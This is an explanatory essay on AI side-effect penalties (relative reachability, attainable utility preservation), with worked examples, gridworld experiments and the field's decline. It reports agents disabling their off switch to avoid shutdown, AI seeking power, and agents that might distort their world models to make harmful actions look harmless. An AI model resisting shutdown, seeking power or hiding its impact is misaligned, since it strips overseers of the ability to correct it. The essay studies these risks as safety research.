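# Impact measures and learned world models: why side-effect penalties lost momentum and whether better models could revive them

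## What problem were impact measures meant to solve?

An impact measure is a formula that scores how much an artificial agent's action changes the world. A designer subtracts this score from the agent's reward as a penalty, hoping the agent will do its task and leave everything else mostly alone. The penalty is meant to prevent side effects, which are changes the agent makes to its surroundings that its task did not require and its reward does not account for. Two such penalties, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, attracted most of the attention between 2018 and 2021, after which the main researchers behind them moved to other work.

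Both penalties belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from reward. Suppose a robot has to cross a room with a vase in the middle. The *state* is the situation at one moment, here the robot's position and whether the vase is whole. At each time step the robot takes an *action*, such as a step forward or left, and the world moves to a new state. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. The *reward* is a number the agent receives after each action; here the designer gives 1 for reaching the far side and 0 for anything else. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward received $n$ steps from now by $\gamma^n$. Researchers call this setup a Markov decision process. Most work on side effects adds a *no-op*, the action of doing nothing for one step.

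Suppose the straight path, through the vase, takes six steps, the way round takes eight, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The straight path is then worth $0.9^6$, about 0.53, and the detour $0.9^8$, about 0.43. Because the reward doesn't depend on the vase, a robot that maximises its discounted reward will take the straight path and break it.

### Why a designer cannot list every vase

A negative reward for breaking the vase would protect the vase, but the robot could still short out an electrical socket or damage the walls. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) doubted that anyone could identify and penalise every such disruption in advance. More generally, they argued that a reward covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the others. An agent that optimises such a reward may cause a major disruption for a tiny gain on the task.

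The list of forbidden effects also has to grow with the agent's abilities. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) gives the example of a designer who starts with "don't kill anyone" and then has to forbid imprisonment, loss of happiness and loss of liberty as the AI gains more ways to affect people. A more capable agent can also cause effects that nobody thought to put on the list.

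AI researchers had met a similar difficulty decades earlier, when they were programming robots in logic. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, called it the frame problem, which they encountered while developing a formalism for reasoning about actions. Suppose a red robot moves from A to B. The rule for moving implies that the robot is now at B, but not that it is still red. The programmer has to state that separately, along with every other fact that the move leaves unchanged. The 2004 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* defines the problem as representing the effects of an action without having to spell out a large number of obvious non-effects. A later version of the entry describes this technical problem as "more-or-less solved" for logic-based AI.

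Logicians needed a short way to state what does not change, whereas a reward designer needs a short way to state what *should* not change. Better logic or better prediction does not solve the designer's problem on its own, because a robot can predict that the vase will break and still have no reason to go round it. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) connects the two problems by splitting the reward into two components. One describes the task, and designers can usually get it roughly right because they are thinking about it. The other describes how the agent should treat its environment whatever the task, and it has to cover everything else that could happen.

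An impact penalty is a simple stand-in for this environmental component. It makes "leave things as they are" the default and penalizes the agent for departing from it. Lindner and colleagues, following earlier work by Rohin Shah and colleagues, justified the default by noting that people have already arranged most environments to suit themselves, so an arbitrary change is more likely to do harm than good. This holds only on average, and Amodei and colleagues conceded that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

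### The penalty

Most proposals share one form. At each step the agent receives

$$r_{\text{task}}(s_t, a_t) \;-\; \lambda \cdot d(s_{t+1},\, b_{t+1})$$

where $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, $a_t$ is the action the agent takes there and $s_{t+1}$ is the state that results. The formula has three parts for a designer to choose.

The *baseline*, $b$, is the state with which the designer compares the result, such as the room at the start or the room as it would be if the robot had stood still. The *deviation measure*, $d$, turns the difference between the actual state and the baseline into a number. The *penalty weight*, $\lambda$ (some papers write $\beta$ or $\mu$), sets how much that number counts against the task reward. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) loosely interpret $\lambda$ as the designer's belief about how wrong the task reward might be, so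 a designer who trusts the reward less should set a higher weight.

In the room example, suppose that a broken vase counts as a deviation of 1 and that the robot is penalized for it once, at the third step. The penalty then lowers the robot's return by $0.9^3\lambda$, or about $0.73\lambda$, while the shortcut raises it by only 0.10. The robot therefore goes around the vase if $\lambda$ is above roughly 0.14.

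Some tasks require breaking things. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) contrasts the vase with the eggs an agent must break to make an omelette. Breaking an egg is as irreversible as breaking a vase, but here the designer wants it. A hard constraint against ever making the starting state unreachable would stop the agent from cooking the omelette, however large the reward. A penalty allows a trade-off. Suppose, with the same numbers as before, that the omelette earns a reward of 1 at the sixth step, worth 0.53, and breaking the eggs causes a deviation of 1 at the third step. The agent then does better by cooking as long as $\lambda$ stays below about 0.73. So in this toy case, any weight between 0.14 and 0.73 produces both the behaviours the designer wants.

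The deviation measure gave breaking the vase and breaking the eggs the same score. The agent spared the vase and broke the eggs because it could easily avoid the vase but could not do the task without breaking the eggs. The method is attractive because nobody has to tell the agent which breakage is acceptable, but it works only if the weight $\lambda$ falls in the right range. If $\lambda$ is too low, the agent breaks the vase, and if it is too high, the agent does nothing. As a precaution for very capable systems, Armstrong and Levinstein put an upper bound on the task reward and none on the penalty, so that no gain on the task could outweigh an enormous impact.

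### What people hoped for

The modest aim was to reduce ordinary accidents. A cleaning robot should not knock over the furniture, and a program that removes a virus should not delete files it could have left alone. Turner and colleagues made this aim more precise by treating reward design as a repeated game in which the designer writes a reward, the agent optimises it, and the designer corrects it after seeing what goes wrong. Correcting the reward fixes the problem if a factory robot goes to the wrong place, but it comes too late if the robot has already wrecked an expensive machine. On this view, the penalty is meant to keep mistakes correctable while the designer is still working out what reward to write.

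Armstrong and Levinstein worried about superintelligent systems, for which harmless-sounding goals become dangerous. A system told to filter spam could do so by shutting down the internet, and one told to cure a person's cancer could kill the patient and every cell in her body. They argued that a sound definition of low impact would make many such goals safe even for a very powerful AI, which would filter a few more messages and otherwise do nothing disruptive. Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind, lead author of the relative reachability paper, similarly said in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP that many imagined catastrophes can be seen as side effects. One is the well-known scenario in which an AI told to make paperclips converts the Earth into them. Krakovna called the research "minimalistic value alignment" because human values are complicated and it might be easier to capture a general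 rule about what people do not want.

This larger hope assumes that low impact is a simpler idea than goodness. According to the entry *Low impact* in the alignment encyclopedia Arbital, "have fewer side effects" might have a simple core that an AI could learn from a manageable amount of training, whereas a list of bad effects has no such core, because "bad" depends on human values in all their detail. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, illustrated the goal with a task from Eliezer Yudkowsky: put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate, and do nothing else. Making such strawberries is far beyond present technology, but low-impact research concerns the requirement to do nothing else.

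Alexander Turner, the lead author of *Conservative Agency*, came to care most about power. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to switch the agent off, so a capable agent has a reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off. *Impact Regularization*, an overview by Turner and Multicore, describes the hope that attainable utility preservation would stop an AI from taking control away from people by penalizing it for gaining or losing control over the future. Minor side effects, such as a broken vase, hardly matter to this aim.

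Research on impact measures also had a more theoretical benefit, which was to clarify what "impact" means. The early proposals treated it as a distance between two states of the world. Turner redefined it as a change in someone's ability to achieve their goals, which would explain why rearranging air molecules seems like no impact and losing a job seems like a large one. This definition could be useful even if nobody put it in a reward function.

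These aims set very different standards. A penalty that prevented nine breakages out of ten would be a good safety feature in a household robot. In a superintelligent agent, the tenth case could be catastrophic, and the Arbital entry warns that such an agent would be under pressure to find plans whose effects an imperfect definition of impact fails to count. Some of the arguments over whether impact measures "work" were about which standard to apply. Barnett (2019), in *Understanding Recent Impact Measures*, reported general disagreement, scattered across forum comments, about what the measures were for.

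### From a forum post to two penalties

Work on impact measures began around early 2012 with *The mathematics of reduced impact: help needed*, a post on the forum LessWrong by Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong imagined a master AI that writes the code for a second AI and sends it down a wire, where a random event has a small chance of erasing it. The second AI's impact is the difference between the futures in which the code arrives and those in which it does not. The master AI's goal would be to get up to a thousand paperclips while keeping that impact as small as possible. Armstrong hoped that reduced impact would give people time to correct errors. One commenter objected that a huge penalty defined over the whole world would obviously lead an AI to exert a great deal of power to keep the penalty down.

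Little followed for five years. Barnett's survey of the early literature found four papers, including Armstrong's original article. The most widely read treatment in that period was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in which researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley listed side effects among five practical problems for machine learning. Amodei and colleagues proposed an "impact regularizer" and described its difficulties. An agent penalized for any distance from the initial state will resist every change, including changes that people make. It is better to compare with the state that would result if the agent were passive, but suddenly becoming passive while carrying a heavy box is not safe. Whether a spinning fan counts as constant or as constantly changing also depends on how the designer describes the state.

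Armstrong and Levinstein's paper, dated 2015 but posted in 2017, developed the 2012 proposal at length. Their baseline was the world in which nobody ever succeeds in turning the AI on. The fundamental challenge, they wrote, is that every act physically changes everything in its future. One of their answers was to describe the world by millions or billions of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, and penalise changes in them.

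Up to this point, the argument had relied mostly on thought experiments. In June 2018, Krakovna and colleagues introduced relative reachability, which penalises an agent for losing the ability to reach states it could have reached from the baseline, and tested it with learning agents in small grid worlds. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, explained the method to a general audience the same month. Later that year, Turner, under the name TurnTrout (2018), proposed attainable utility preservation in *Towards a New Impact Measure*. This method penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals. The formal paper, *Conservative Agency*, followed in February 2019 and also included grid-world experiments. Barnett, writing that August, thought research had sped up significantly.

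Work on impact measures continues. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) starts from attainable utility preservation and looks for a better way to set $\lambda$. But the field lost the momentum it had in 2018 and 2019, and there are two quite different explanations why.

One explanation is that the penalties needed components that nobody could build at the time. In 2018, Krakovna listed several obstacles: realistic environments contain too many states to check, the agent does not know all of them when training begins, and the default outcome is hard to define and simulate. Naiff and Goel later sorted the requirements into a default world, a measure of impact and a model that predicts what an action will do. If those were the gaps, large learned world models might fill some of them, since they predict what will follow from an action in a given situation. The other explanation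 is that the idea itself was flawed. Shah, whom Barnett quotes, thought it hard for any measure to be independent of human values, rule out every catastrophic plan and still let the AI do something useful, all at once. Better prediction does not obviously make that easier. Whether the penalties are worth reviving depends on which explanation is closer to the truth.

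## How do the two penalties turn impact into a number?

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation are two choices of deviation measure, the part of the penalty that quantifies how far the actual state is from the baseline. Both compare what the agent could still do from each state, rather than comparing the states feature by feature.

One small example will serve for all the formulas. An agent stands in a corridor with three positions: the near end, the middle and the far end. From the middle it can knock over a vase, which nobody can mend. Three positions and two conditions of the vase make six states. The agent starts in the middle, and the baseline is the state in which it has done nothing, so in the baseline it is still in the middle and the vase is whole. (Choosing a baseline is harder when the world changes by itself.)

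### Reachability

Reachability measures how easily an agent can get from one state to another. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

Here $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the agent needs to get from $x$ to $y$ under policy $\pi$, and $\gamma_r$ is the penalty's discount factor, which can differ from the task reward's. The $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance, since the same action can have different results, and the $\max$ picks the policy that is best at reaching $y$. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at $y$ and 0 if it can never get there. If it needs three steps and $\gamma_r$ is 0.9, reachability is $0.9^3$, about 0.73.

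Setting $\gamma_r$ to 1 gives *undiscounted* reachability. $R(x;y)$ is then the agent's highest achievable probability of ever reaching $y$ from $x$, regardless of how many steps it takes.

In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, the agent learned these numbers as it acted. It started by treating each state as reachable only from itself. Whenever it moved from one state to another, it found every pair of states that the new step connected and updated the shortest known route between them. This method works only if the same action in the same state always has the same result.

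The simplest penalty built on this idea is *unreachability*, which measures how hard it is to get back from the actual state $s$ to the baseline state $b$:

$$d_{UR}(s;b) = 1 - R(s;b)$$

Work on safe exploration, which tries to keep agents from doing irreparable damage while they learn, had long used a similar test as a constraint. The agent may not take an action that makes the starting state too hard to reach.

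In the corridor, undiscounted unreachability distinguishes reversible effects from irreversible ones, but it doesn't measure how much irreversible damage the agent does. If the agent walks to the far end, the penalty is 0 because it can walk back. If it breaks the vase, the penalty is 1 because it can never return to the baseline. Since 1 is the maximum, in a corridor with a hundred vases the penalty would be the same for breaking one as for breaking all of them.

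This is a serious fault because many tasks require an irreversible action. Once an agent has cracked the eggs for an omelette, it has already incurred the full penalty, so breaking the crockery adds no further penalty. Krakovna called this a "what the hell effect".

### Relative reachability

The repair is to stop looking at the baseline state alone and check how the agent's action affects its access to every state. The relative reachability measure is

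$$d_{RR}(s;b) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(b;x) - R(s;x),\, 0\big)$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all states and $|\mathcal{S}|$ is their number. For each state $x$, the formula takes the reachability of $x$ from the baseline and subtracts its reachability from the actual state. A positive result is a loss, and it counts. A negative result is a gain, and the $\max$ replaces it with 0, an operation known as truncation. The measure is the average over all states.

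In the one-vase corridor, the agent can reach all six states from the baseline, including the three with a broken vase, since it could break the vase later. Once the vase is broken, it can reach only those three. It has lost three of the six states, so undiscounted relative reachability is 3/6, or 0.5.

With two vases, the penalty depends on how many the agent breaks. There are twelve states, because each of the three positions goes with four combinations of whole and broken vases. Breaking one vase makes six states unreachable, which gives a penalty of 0.5. Breaking both makes nine unreachable, which gives 0.75.

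But it does so rather weakly. A third vase would bring the score to 0.875, and in general $k$ broken vases score $1 - 2^{-k}$. The penalty for breaking a hundred vases is therefore less than twice the penalty for breaking one, and an agent that has already broken ten avoids almost no further penalty by sparing the eleventh. So the "what the hell effect" survives in a milder form. This happens because every combination of vases counts as a separate state and all states carry the same weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving the states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback, because people care much more about being able to reach some states than others.

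The choice of discount also matters. Suppose that the agent could mend the vase, but only with ten steps of work. Undiscounted relative reachability would then be 0, because the agent can still reach every state eventually. When Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked about a vase that the agent could fix, Krakovna answered that one can discount, because mending takes time and so makes the intact-vase states less reachable than if the agent had gone around the vase. With $\gamma_r$ at 0.9, breaking the mendable vase scores about 0.30, against 0.47 for one that nobody can mend. But discounting also penalizes harmless movement. Walking from the middle to the far end puts most states one step further away, and scores 0.07.

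### Attainable utility

In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli compared options as Krakovna had, but counted goals instead of states. The designer will probably have to correct the reward later, so the agent has to preserve its ability to do well under the corrected reward, which nobody has written down yet.

Damage tends to affect many goals at once. Spilt paint gets in the way of every goal that involves a clean floor, and a broken machine gets in the way of making anything the machine could have made. If an agent preserves its ability to achieve a wide range of goals, it will often preserve its ability to achieve the right one, even if that goal isn't in the range. Because impact here means a change in what an agent can achieve, nobody has to tell the agent that vases are objects or that they matter.

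To turn this into a formula, the designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_N$, which serve only to compute the penalty. For each one the agent learns a *Q-function*. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most discounted reward of type $i$ that the agent could collect if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and from then on did nothing but pursue $R_i$. This is the "attainable utility" in the method's name. Writing $\varnothing$ for the no-op, the agent's total reward is

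$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The numerator adds up how much the action changes each attainable utility, compared with doing nothing. It uses absolute values, so a rise counts as much as a fall. The denominator is the total utility the agent could attain after doing nothing, and dividing by it expresses the penalty as a proportion of that total. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives the same measure and normalisation.

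In the corridor example, with a discount of 0.9, the agent has two auxiliary goals. The first gives a reward of 1 for every step the vase is intact, and the second gives 1 for every step the agent is at the far end. The simplest calculation compares the states that result from each action. If the agent does nothing, the vase stays whole and the first goal is worth $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. The agent could get to the far end in one step and stay there, so the second goal is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. If the agent breaks the vase, the first goal is worth 0 and the second is still worth 9. The two changes are 10 and 0, an average of 5. Dividing the total change by the total value attainable after doing nothing gives 10/19, or about 0.53.

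Turner's Q-functions also include the reward for the step on which the agent acts, when the vase is still whole, so the fraction changes slightly to 9/18.1, or about 0.50.

In the following table, the attainable utility column uses the values of the resulting states.

| What the agent does | Unreachability, undiscounted | Relative reachability, undiscounted | Relative reachability, discount 0.9 | Attainable utility, normalised, discount 0.9 |
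|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the far end | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Breaks a vase that takes ten steps to mend | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Breaks a vase that nobody can mend | 1 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The penalty for walking depends heavily on the discount factor. Turner and colleagues found that low discount factors made the penalty for movement large, because the attainable utilities then depend mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings. They got their best results in one test with a discount factor of about 0.996. At that setting, the penalty would be 0.002 for walking to the far end of the corridor and still 0.50 for breaking the vase.

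Normalising is necessary because the size of a reward is arbitrary. If a designer multiplies a reward function by 100, the best policy stays the same, but the raw penalty grows a hundredfold. Dividing by the total cancels this change if all the auxiliary rewards grow by the same factor. If only the vase reward grew a hundredfold, the penalty for breaking the vase would rise from 10/19 to 1000/1009, so the designer still decides, perhaps without noticing, how much each goal counts. The division also requires positive auxiliary rewards. For other cases, Turner and colleagues suggested dividing by the penalty for some mild action.

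Expressing the penalty as a proportion makes $\lambda$ easier to interpret. In Turner's test worlds, the episode ends when the agent reaches its goal. The agent can attain nothing after that, so finishing the task changes the attainable utilities by 100 percent. The agent therefore receives a net reward of $1 - \lambda$ for finishing, and it never finishes when $\lambda$ is above 1.

### Whose abilities?

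It is somewhat odd to protect a person's vase by preserving a robot's options. Filan suggested to Turner on AXRP in 2021 that when a vase breaks, the loss seems to be the owner's rather than the robot's, since the owner can no longer put it on the table. Turner agreed that convenience was a large part of the reason for using the robot's abilities. A designer knows which actions a robot can take, but nobody knows how to write down all the actions open to a human.

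Turner's more substantive defence was that people can lose only so much if they can still correct the robot and it can still do the right thing once corrected. This assumes that what the robot could achieve roughly corresponds to what its owners would value, which isn't always true. Turner gave the counterexample of a robot that can drink more coffee per minute than a person can.

The substitution works best when the agent and the people it serves depend on the same nearby objects. In a note added in 2021 to *Attainable Utility Preservation*, a walk-through of the experiments, Turner wrote that the auxiliary values reflect side effects when an agent physically handles things around it, but may not reflect effects on the other side of the world. A program that trades shares or writes emails could do a lot of damage without changing its own auxiliary values much.

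### One formula for both

Krakovna and colleagues showed that the two measures have the same structure. Both are *value-difference measures*, of the form

$$d_{VD}(s;b) = \sum_{x} w_x \, f\big(V_x(b) - V_x(s)\big)$$

where $x$ runs over some list of things worth being able to do, $V_x$ says how well the agent can do each of them from a given state, $w_x$ is a weight, and $f$ says how to treat the difference.

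For relative reachability, the list contains every state, $V_x(s)$ is the reachability $R(s;x)$, each weight is $1/|\mathcal{S}|$, and $f(d) = \max(d, 0)$. For attainable utility, the list contains the auxiliary rewards, $V_x(s)$ is the most of reward $x$ that the agent can collect, each weight is $1/N$, and $f(d) = |d|$. This unnormalised version gives the average of 5 in the corridor. Naiff and Goel fit Turner's normalised version into the same form by setting the weight to one over the total attainable utility. They also observe that unreachability resembles attainable utility with a single auxiliary reward for being in the baseline state, except that this reward changes whenever the baseline does.

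Turner and colleagues call relative reachability a special case of their method, which is nearly right. To turn their method into relative reachability, the designer must supply one auxiliary reward per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, and replace the absolute difference with the truncated one. The agent must also be unable to collect each reward more than once. Otherwise it could reach the state and stay there, which in the corridor would make each attainable utility ten times the corresponding reachability. To avoid this, Krakovna and colleagues assume that the agent cannot reach the state again in the same episode, and Turner and colleagues cap the values at 1.

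The choice of $f$ is independent of the rest of the method, so one can penalise absolute differences in reachability, or only decreases in attainable utility. Researchers can therefore find out by experiment which part of each method causes which behaviour.

### The box in the corner

The main test of whether these measures prevent side effects is a small gridworld from a DeepMind collection of safety tests. A box stands between the agent and its goal, and the agent can push the box but not pull it. If the agent takes the shortest route, it pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays for good. If it takes a slightly longer route, it pushes the box to the right and can still push it back.

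Krakovna and colleagues trained agents here with tabular Q-learning, a basic method that stores one entry for every combination of state and action. The agent received a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each move. Its random exploration decreased over the first 9,000 episodes and stopped for the last 1,000. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight values of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 300, kept the best-performing one, and averaged results over 20 random seeds. They scaled the scores so that the safe route earned 1 and the route that wedges the box earned 0.

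An agent without a penalty scored 0, and so did agents with the unreachability penalty, whichever baseline the researchers used. Agents with the relative reachability or attainable utility penalty scored close to 1.

Unreachability failed because both routes are strictly irreversible. After pushing the box to the right, the agent can push it back, but it ends up on the other side of the box and can never restore the exact starting arrangement. It incurs the maximum penalty either way, so it has no reason to take the longer route. Krakovna conceded on AXRP that one could call this an artefact of the toy environment, but she thought it pointed to something important, which is that irreversibility comes in degrees. For example, a box against a wall can still slide along it, while a box in a corner can't move.

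Unreachability's failure is stronger evidence than the other two measures' successes. The researchers chose $\lambda$ using a performance score that was hidden from the agent and represented the designer's true preferences. No designer has such a score outside a test. Even with that help, no weight made unreachability work. The good results for the other two measures show that a suitable weight exists in this world, but not that a designer could find it without the score.

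Turner and colleagues also ran the box test with auxiliary rewards that assigned each state a random number between 0 and 1, so the rewards carried no information about boxes, corners or what the designer wanted. The agent still took the safe route. They used 30 such rewards by default and found that five were enough. They argued that if the ability to achieve one goal were mostly unrelated to the ability to achieve another, a designer would have to draw an enormous number of random rewards before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects".

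In the corridor, breaking the vase affects how well the agent can achieve even meaningless goals. Suppose each of the six states has a random value between 0 and 1, and ignore the time it takes to walk. The agent does best by going to the most valuable state it can reach and staying there. The best of six random values averages 6/7, while the best of the three still reachable after the vase breaks averages 3/4. Breaking the vase therefore lowers what the agent can attain by an eighth on average, although no reward was designed to protect the vase. The drop shrinks as the number of states grows. With 1,000 reachable states, losing half would lower the average by only about 0.1 percent.

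Turner acknowledged on AXRP that the result had no formal explanation when the paper came out. The intuition was that abilities rise and fall together. An agent that dies can't achieve anything, and one that becomes faster can achieve most things more easily.

### Why count gains as well as losses?

Turner and colleagues gave a reason to penalise an agent for becoming more capable, which seems perverse because nobody loses anything when a robot gets better at doing what people want. They argued that if the reward is mistaken, the agent must remain able to do the right thing and people must remain able to make it do so. A penalty only on losses of capability protects just the first of these.

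When an agent will be switched off unless it intervenes, avoiding shutdown greatly increases what it can attain compared with doing nothing, because shutdown would reduce all its attainable utilities to zero. In the corridor, an agent about to lose power has attainable utilities of 0 and 0 if it does nothing, and 10 and 9 if it disables the switch. The penalty for disabling the switch is 0 with truncated differences, but absolute differences give a total change of 19, nearly twice the raw figure for breaking the vase.

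The same reasoning applies to other ways of gaining power, which Turner understands as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. A robot that copied the keys to every room in a building would make many states easier to reach and none harder, so relative reachability wouldn't penalize it, whereas a penalty based on absolute differences would be large. *Attainable Utility Preservation* notes in a footnote that when the auxiliary rewards are random, the expected penalty, before scaling, is at least as large as the change in the agent's average ability to achieve the goals those rewards represent. This is because the average size of a set of changes can't be less than the size of their average. But an action that makes half of the goals easier and the other half harder can get a large penalty even if it doesn't change the agent's power.

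Krakovna and colleagues warned that penalising gains can hinder an agent from making desirable changes. Before normalisation, a robot that mends a broken lift would incur the same penalty as one that breaks a working lift. In the corridor, the whole 0.05 penalty for walking to the far end comes from a gain, since the agent is now better placed to be at the far end.

### The off-switch test

Turner and colleagues built a gridworld to test this reasoning. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, but the episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables the off switch by touching it. Two steps are too few to reach the goal, so the best outcome is for the agent to leave the switch alone and fail at its task.

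An ordinary Q-learning agent disabled the switch, as did one using relative reachability and one using a version of attainable utility preservation that penalised only decreases. The agent using the full version, which penalised absolute differences, left the switch alone.

It did so only with a further modification. The formula above compares acting now with doing nothing for one step, which isn't long enough to cause shutdown. After waiting one step, an agent pursuing almost any auxiliary goal could still disable the switch on the next, so the two options have nearly the same value. With an auxiliary reward of 1 per step for staying on and a discount of 0.9, Turner calculates a penalty of only 1 for disabling the switch, compared with 10 if the baseline were actual shutdown. The simplest version of the method, which learns the Q-functions by trial and error and compares one step at a time,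 therefore failed the test.

The version that passed used *rollouts*, which are simulations of what happens next. It simulated two cases up to the ninth step, one in which the agent disables the switch and then waits, and one in which it only waits, and compared the agent's prospects at the end of each. By the ninth step, the agent that only waits has been shut off. Any rollout long enough to include the shutdown gave the same result. But rollouts require a model of the environment, and the agents in these experiments had a perfect one.

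Krakovna and colleagues repeated the test with their own implementation and a different baseline, in which the agent never acts. The agent again disabled the switch when the measure penalised only decreases, but not when it penalised absolute differences. This was true of both relative reachability and attainable utility. The protection therefore comes from penalising gains as well as losses, and a designer can have it while still measuring reachable states rather than attainable goals. Turner and colleagues had predicted that relative reachability would pass all their tests if it used their baseline and absolute differences.

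The two groups got different results when they used the starting state as the baseline. Krakovna's agents all left the switch alone, probably because disabling it is irreversible, while Turner's disabled it unless $\lambda$ was above 1. Krakovna and colleagues also found that the contrast between penalizing decreases and penalizing absolute differences disappeared in another gridworld, where an interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. So the result depends partly on how the programmer represents being switched off.

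It also comes from a very small world. By Turner's count, the off-switch level has about 19 states, and nothing in it represents a person who wants the agent to stop. Turner found it encouraging that the penalty produced deference to people who aren't in the environment. But the formula doesn't distinguish a human decision from an accident. If doing nothing would end in the agent's destruction, any action that prevents this raises its attainable utilities from zero, so a robot that steps out of the way of a falling crate incurs the same kind of penalty as one that disables its off switch.

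## Why did the researchers who built them move on?

By the middle of 2022, both Turner and Krakovna had stopped working on impact measures. Less than two years earlier, each had published another paper on them at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and both papers reported progress. Turner's paper tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a gridworld far larger and more chaotic than the box and off-switch tests. The agent earned reward for destroying red patterns and finishing the level, and its reward did not depend on the fragile green patterns nearby. With the penalty added, it destroyed the red patterns and avoided the green ones.

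Krakovna began her paper by asking why side effects matter. She answered that people will later want to do other things in the same place, so she derived a penalty for making unknown future tasks harder. In worlds without chance events, this penalty is equivalent to relative reachability. Krakovna told AXRP in May 2021 that she found this reassuring, because relative reachability had originally been just a formula that seemed to capture impact.

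Turner then spent most of 2022 on a theory of how goals form in people and neural networks. In 2023 he turned to steering vectors, which change a language model's output by adding numbers to its internal activations. Krakovna stayed at DeepMind and, between 2023 and 2025, posted about its alignment team's strategy, how to discuss AI risk, and a short course on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

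Academic researchers in automated planning and reinforcement learning carried on, among them Toryn Klassen and Sandhya Saisubramanian. Charlie Griffin, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a new kind of penalty in *All's Well That Ends Well* (2022), which charges the agent for each change in its distance from the baseline. As Naiff and Goel present it, the penalty for one step is

$$\gamma\, d(s_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) - d(s_t, b_t)$$

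Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and an open door counts as a distance of 1. Opening the door incurs a penalty of 0.9. Closing it on the next step gives a reward of 1, which discounting reduces to 0.9, so the total penalty is zero. The intermediate terms cancel in the same way over a whole episode. If the agent starts at the baseline and the episode ends at step $T$, the total penalty is just $\gamma^T d(s_T, b_T)$, the discounted distance between the final state and the baseline.

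Naiff and Goel still considered low impact a promising approach in 2023, at least in the medium term, but they found little work on agents whose world models are imperfect. Such an agent may change what it counts as impact as it learns. It also has a reason to distort its model so that its actions look harmless. Naiff and Goel suggested that debates over how to define impact might have held the field back, since each definition had turned out to have shortcomings.

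### The doubts of 2019

Some researchers doubted impact measures as a research direction while work on them was still growing. In March 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to protect humanity's long-term prospects, gave Turner $30,000. He was a third-year PhD student with a teaching job and wanted more time for research. Oliver Habryka, who recommended the grant, wrote in the fund's *April 2019* (2019) report that he admired Turner for reading widely in mathematics, thinking independently early on and asking for criticism. But he thought impact measures "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on the core problems of alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want.

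Several researchers Habryka had spoken to agreed. Others whose judgement he trusted were excited about Turner's work. He wrote that without their endorsement he would probably not have recommended the grant, and would have worried that it might draw attention away from better approaches and bring dubious philosophical assumptions into the field.

Turner responded by asking LessWrong readers to explain this pessimism. In *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* (Turner, 2019), he distinguished two grounds for it, that the problem might be too hard to solve and that a full solution might not be useful. He then gave himself five minutes to list every reason he could think of, and most concerned usefulness.

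Competition was one reason, since a company racing its rivals has an incentive to skip impact penalties. A penalty takes time to implement and computing power to run, and it lengthens training if the designers start with a very cautious agent and relax the penalty gradually.

Turner also saw no clear path from low-impact agents to a good and stable future. A penalty would matter most if people knew how to build powerful AI but not how to align it. They would then have to use their restrained agents to reach safety before anyone removed the restraint. The first developer to set the penalty too low, or to drop it, "ends the game". If twenty developers each had an independent 95 percent chance of keeping an adequate penalty for a year, there would be only a 36 percent chance that all of them did.

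Turner quoted a deeper objection from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. People want AI to help them negotiate agreements, improve institutions and build better AI, and doing any of these well would change the world a great deal. Christiano expected that if things went badly, it would probably be because the world was changing ever faster and people had to rely on AI systems they no longer understood. In that scenario, the problem is not that people ask for a small impact and get a large one. Limiting each agent's impact would not obviously prevent it, because no single agent would need to do anything drastic. Christiano thought low impact would be the right aim if humanity could build world-changing AI, had agreed not to, and feared doing so by accident, but he considered this situation unlikely, though coherent.

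Wei Dai also pointed out that attainable utility preservation aimed only to prevent catastrophes, so an AI that relied on it alone for safety would be unsuitable for ordinary jobs, such as inventing a better product, where smaller harms matter too. Abram Demski disliked giving developers a slider between "safety" and "capability" and hoping they would choose well. As a fallback, he preferred mild optimization, in which the agent does not push hard towards any objective. An agent with an impact penalty may still push very hard, and will exploit any error in the penalty.

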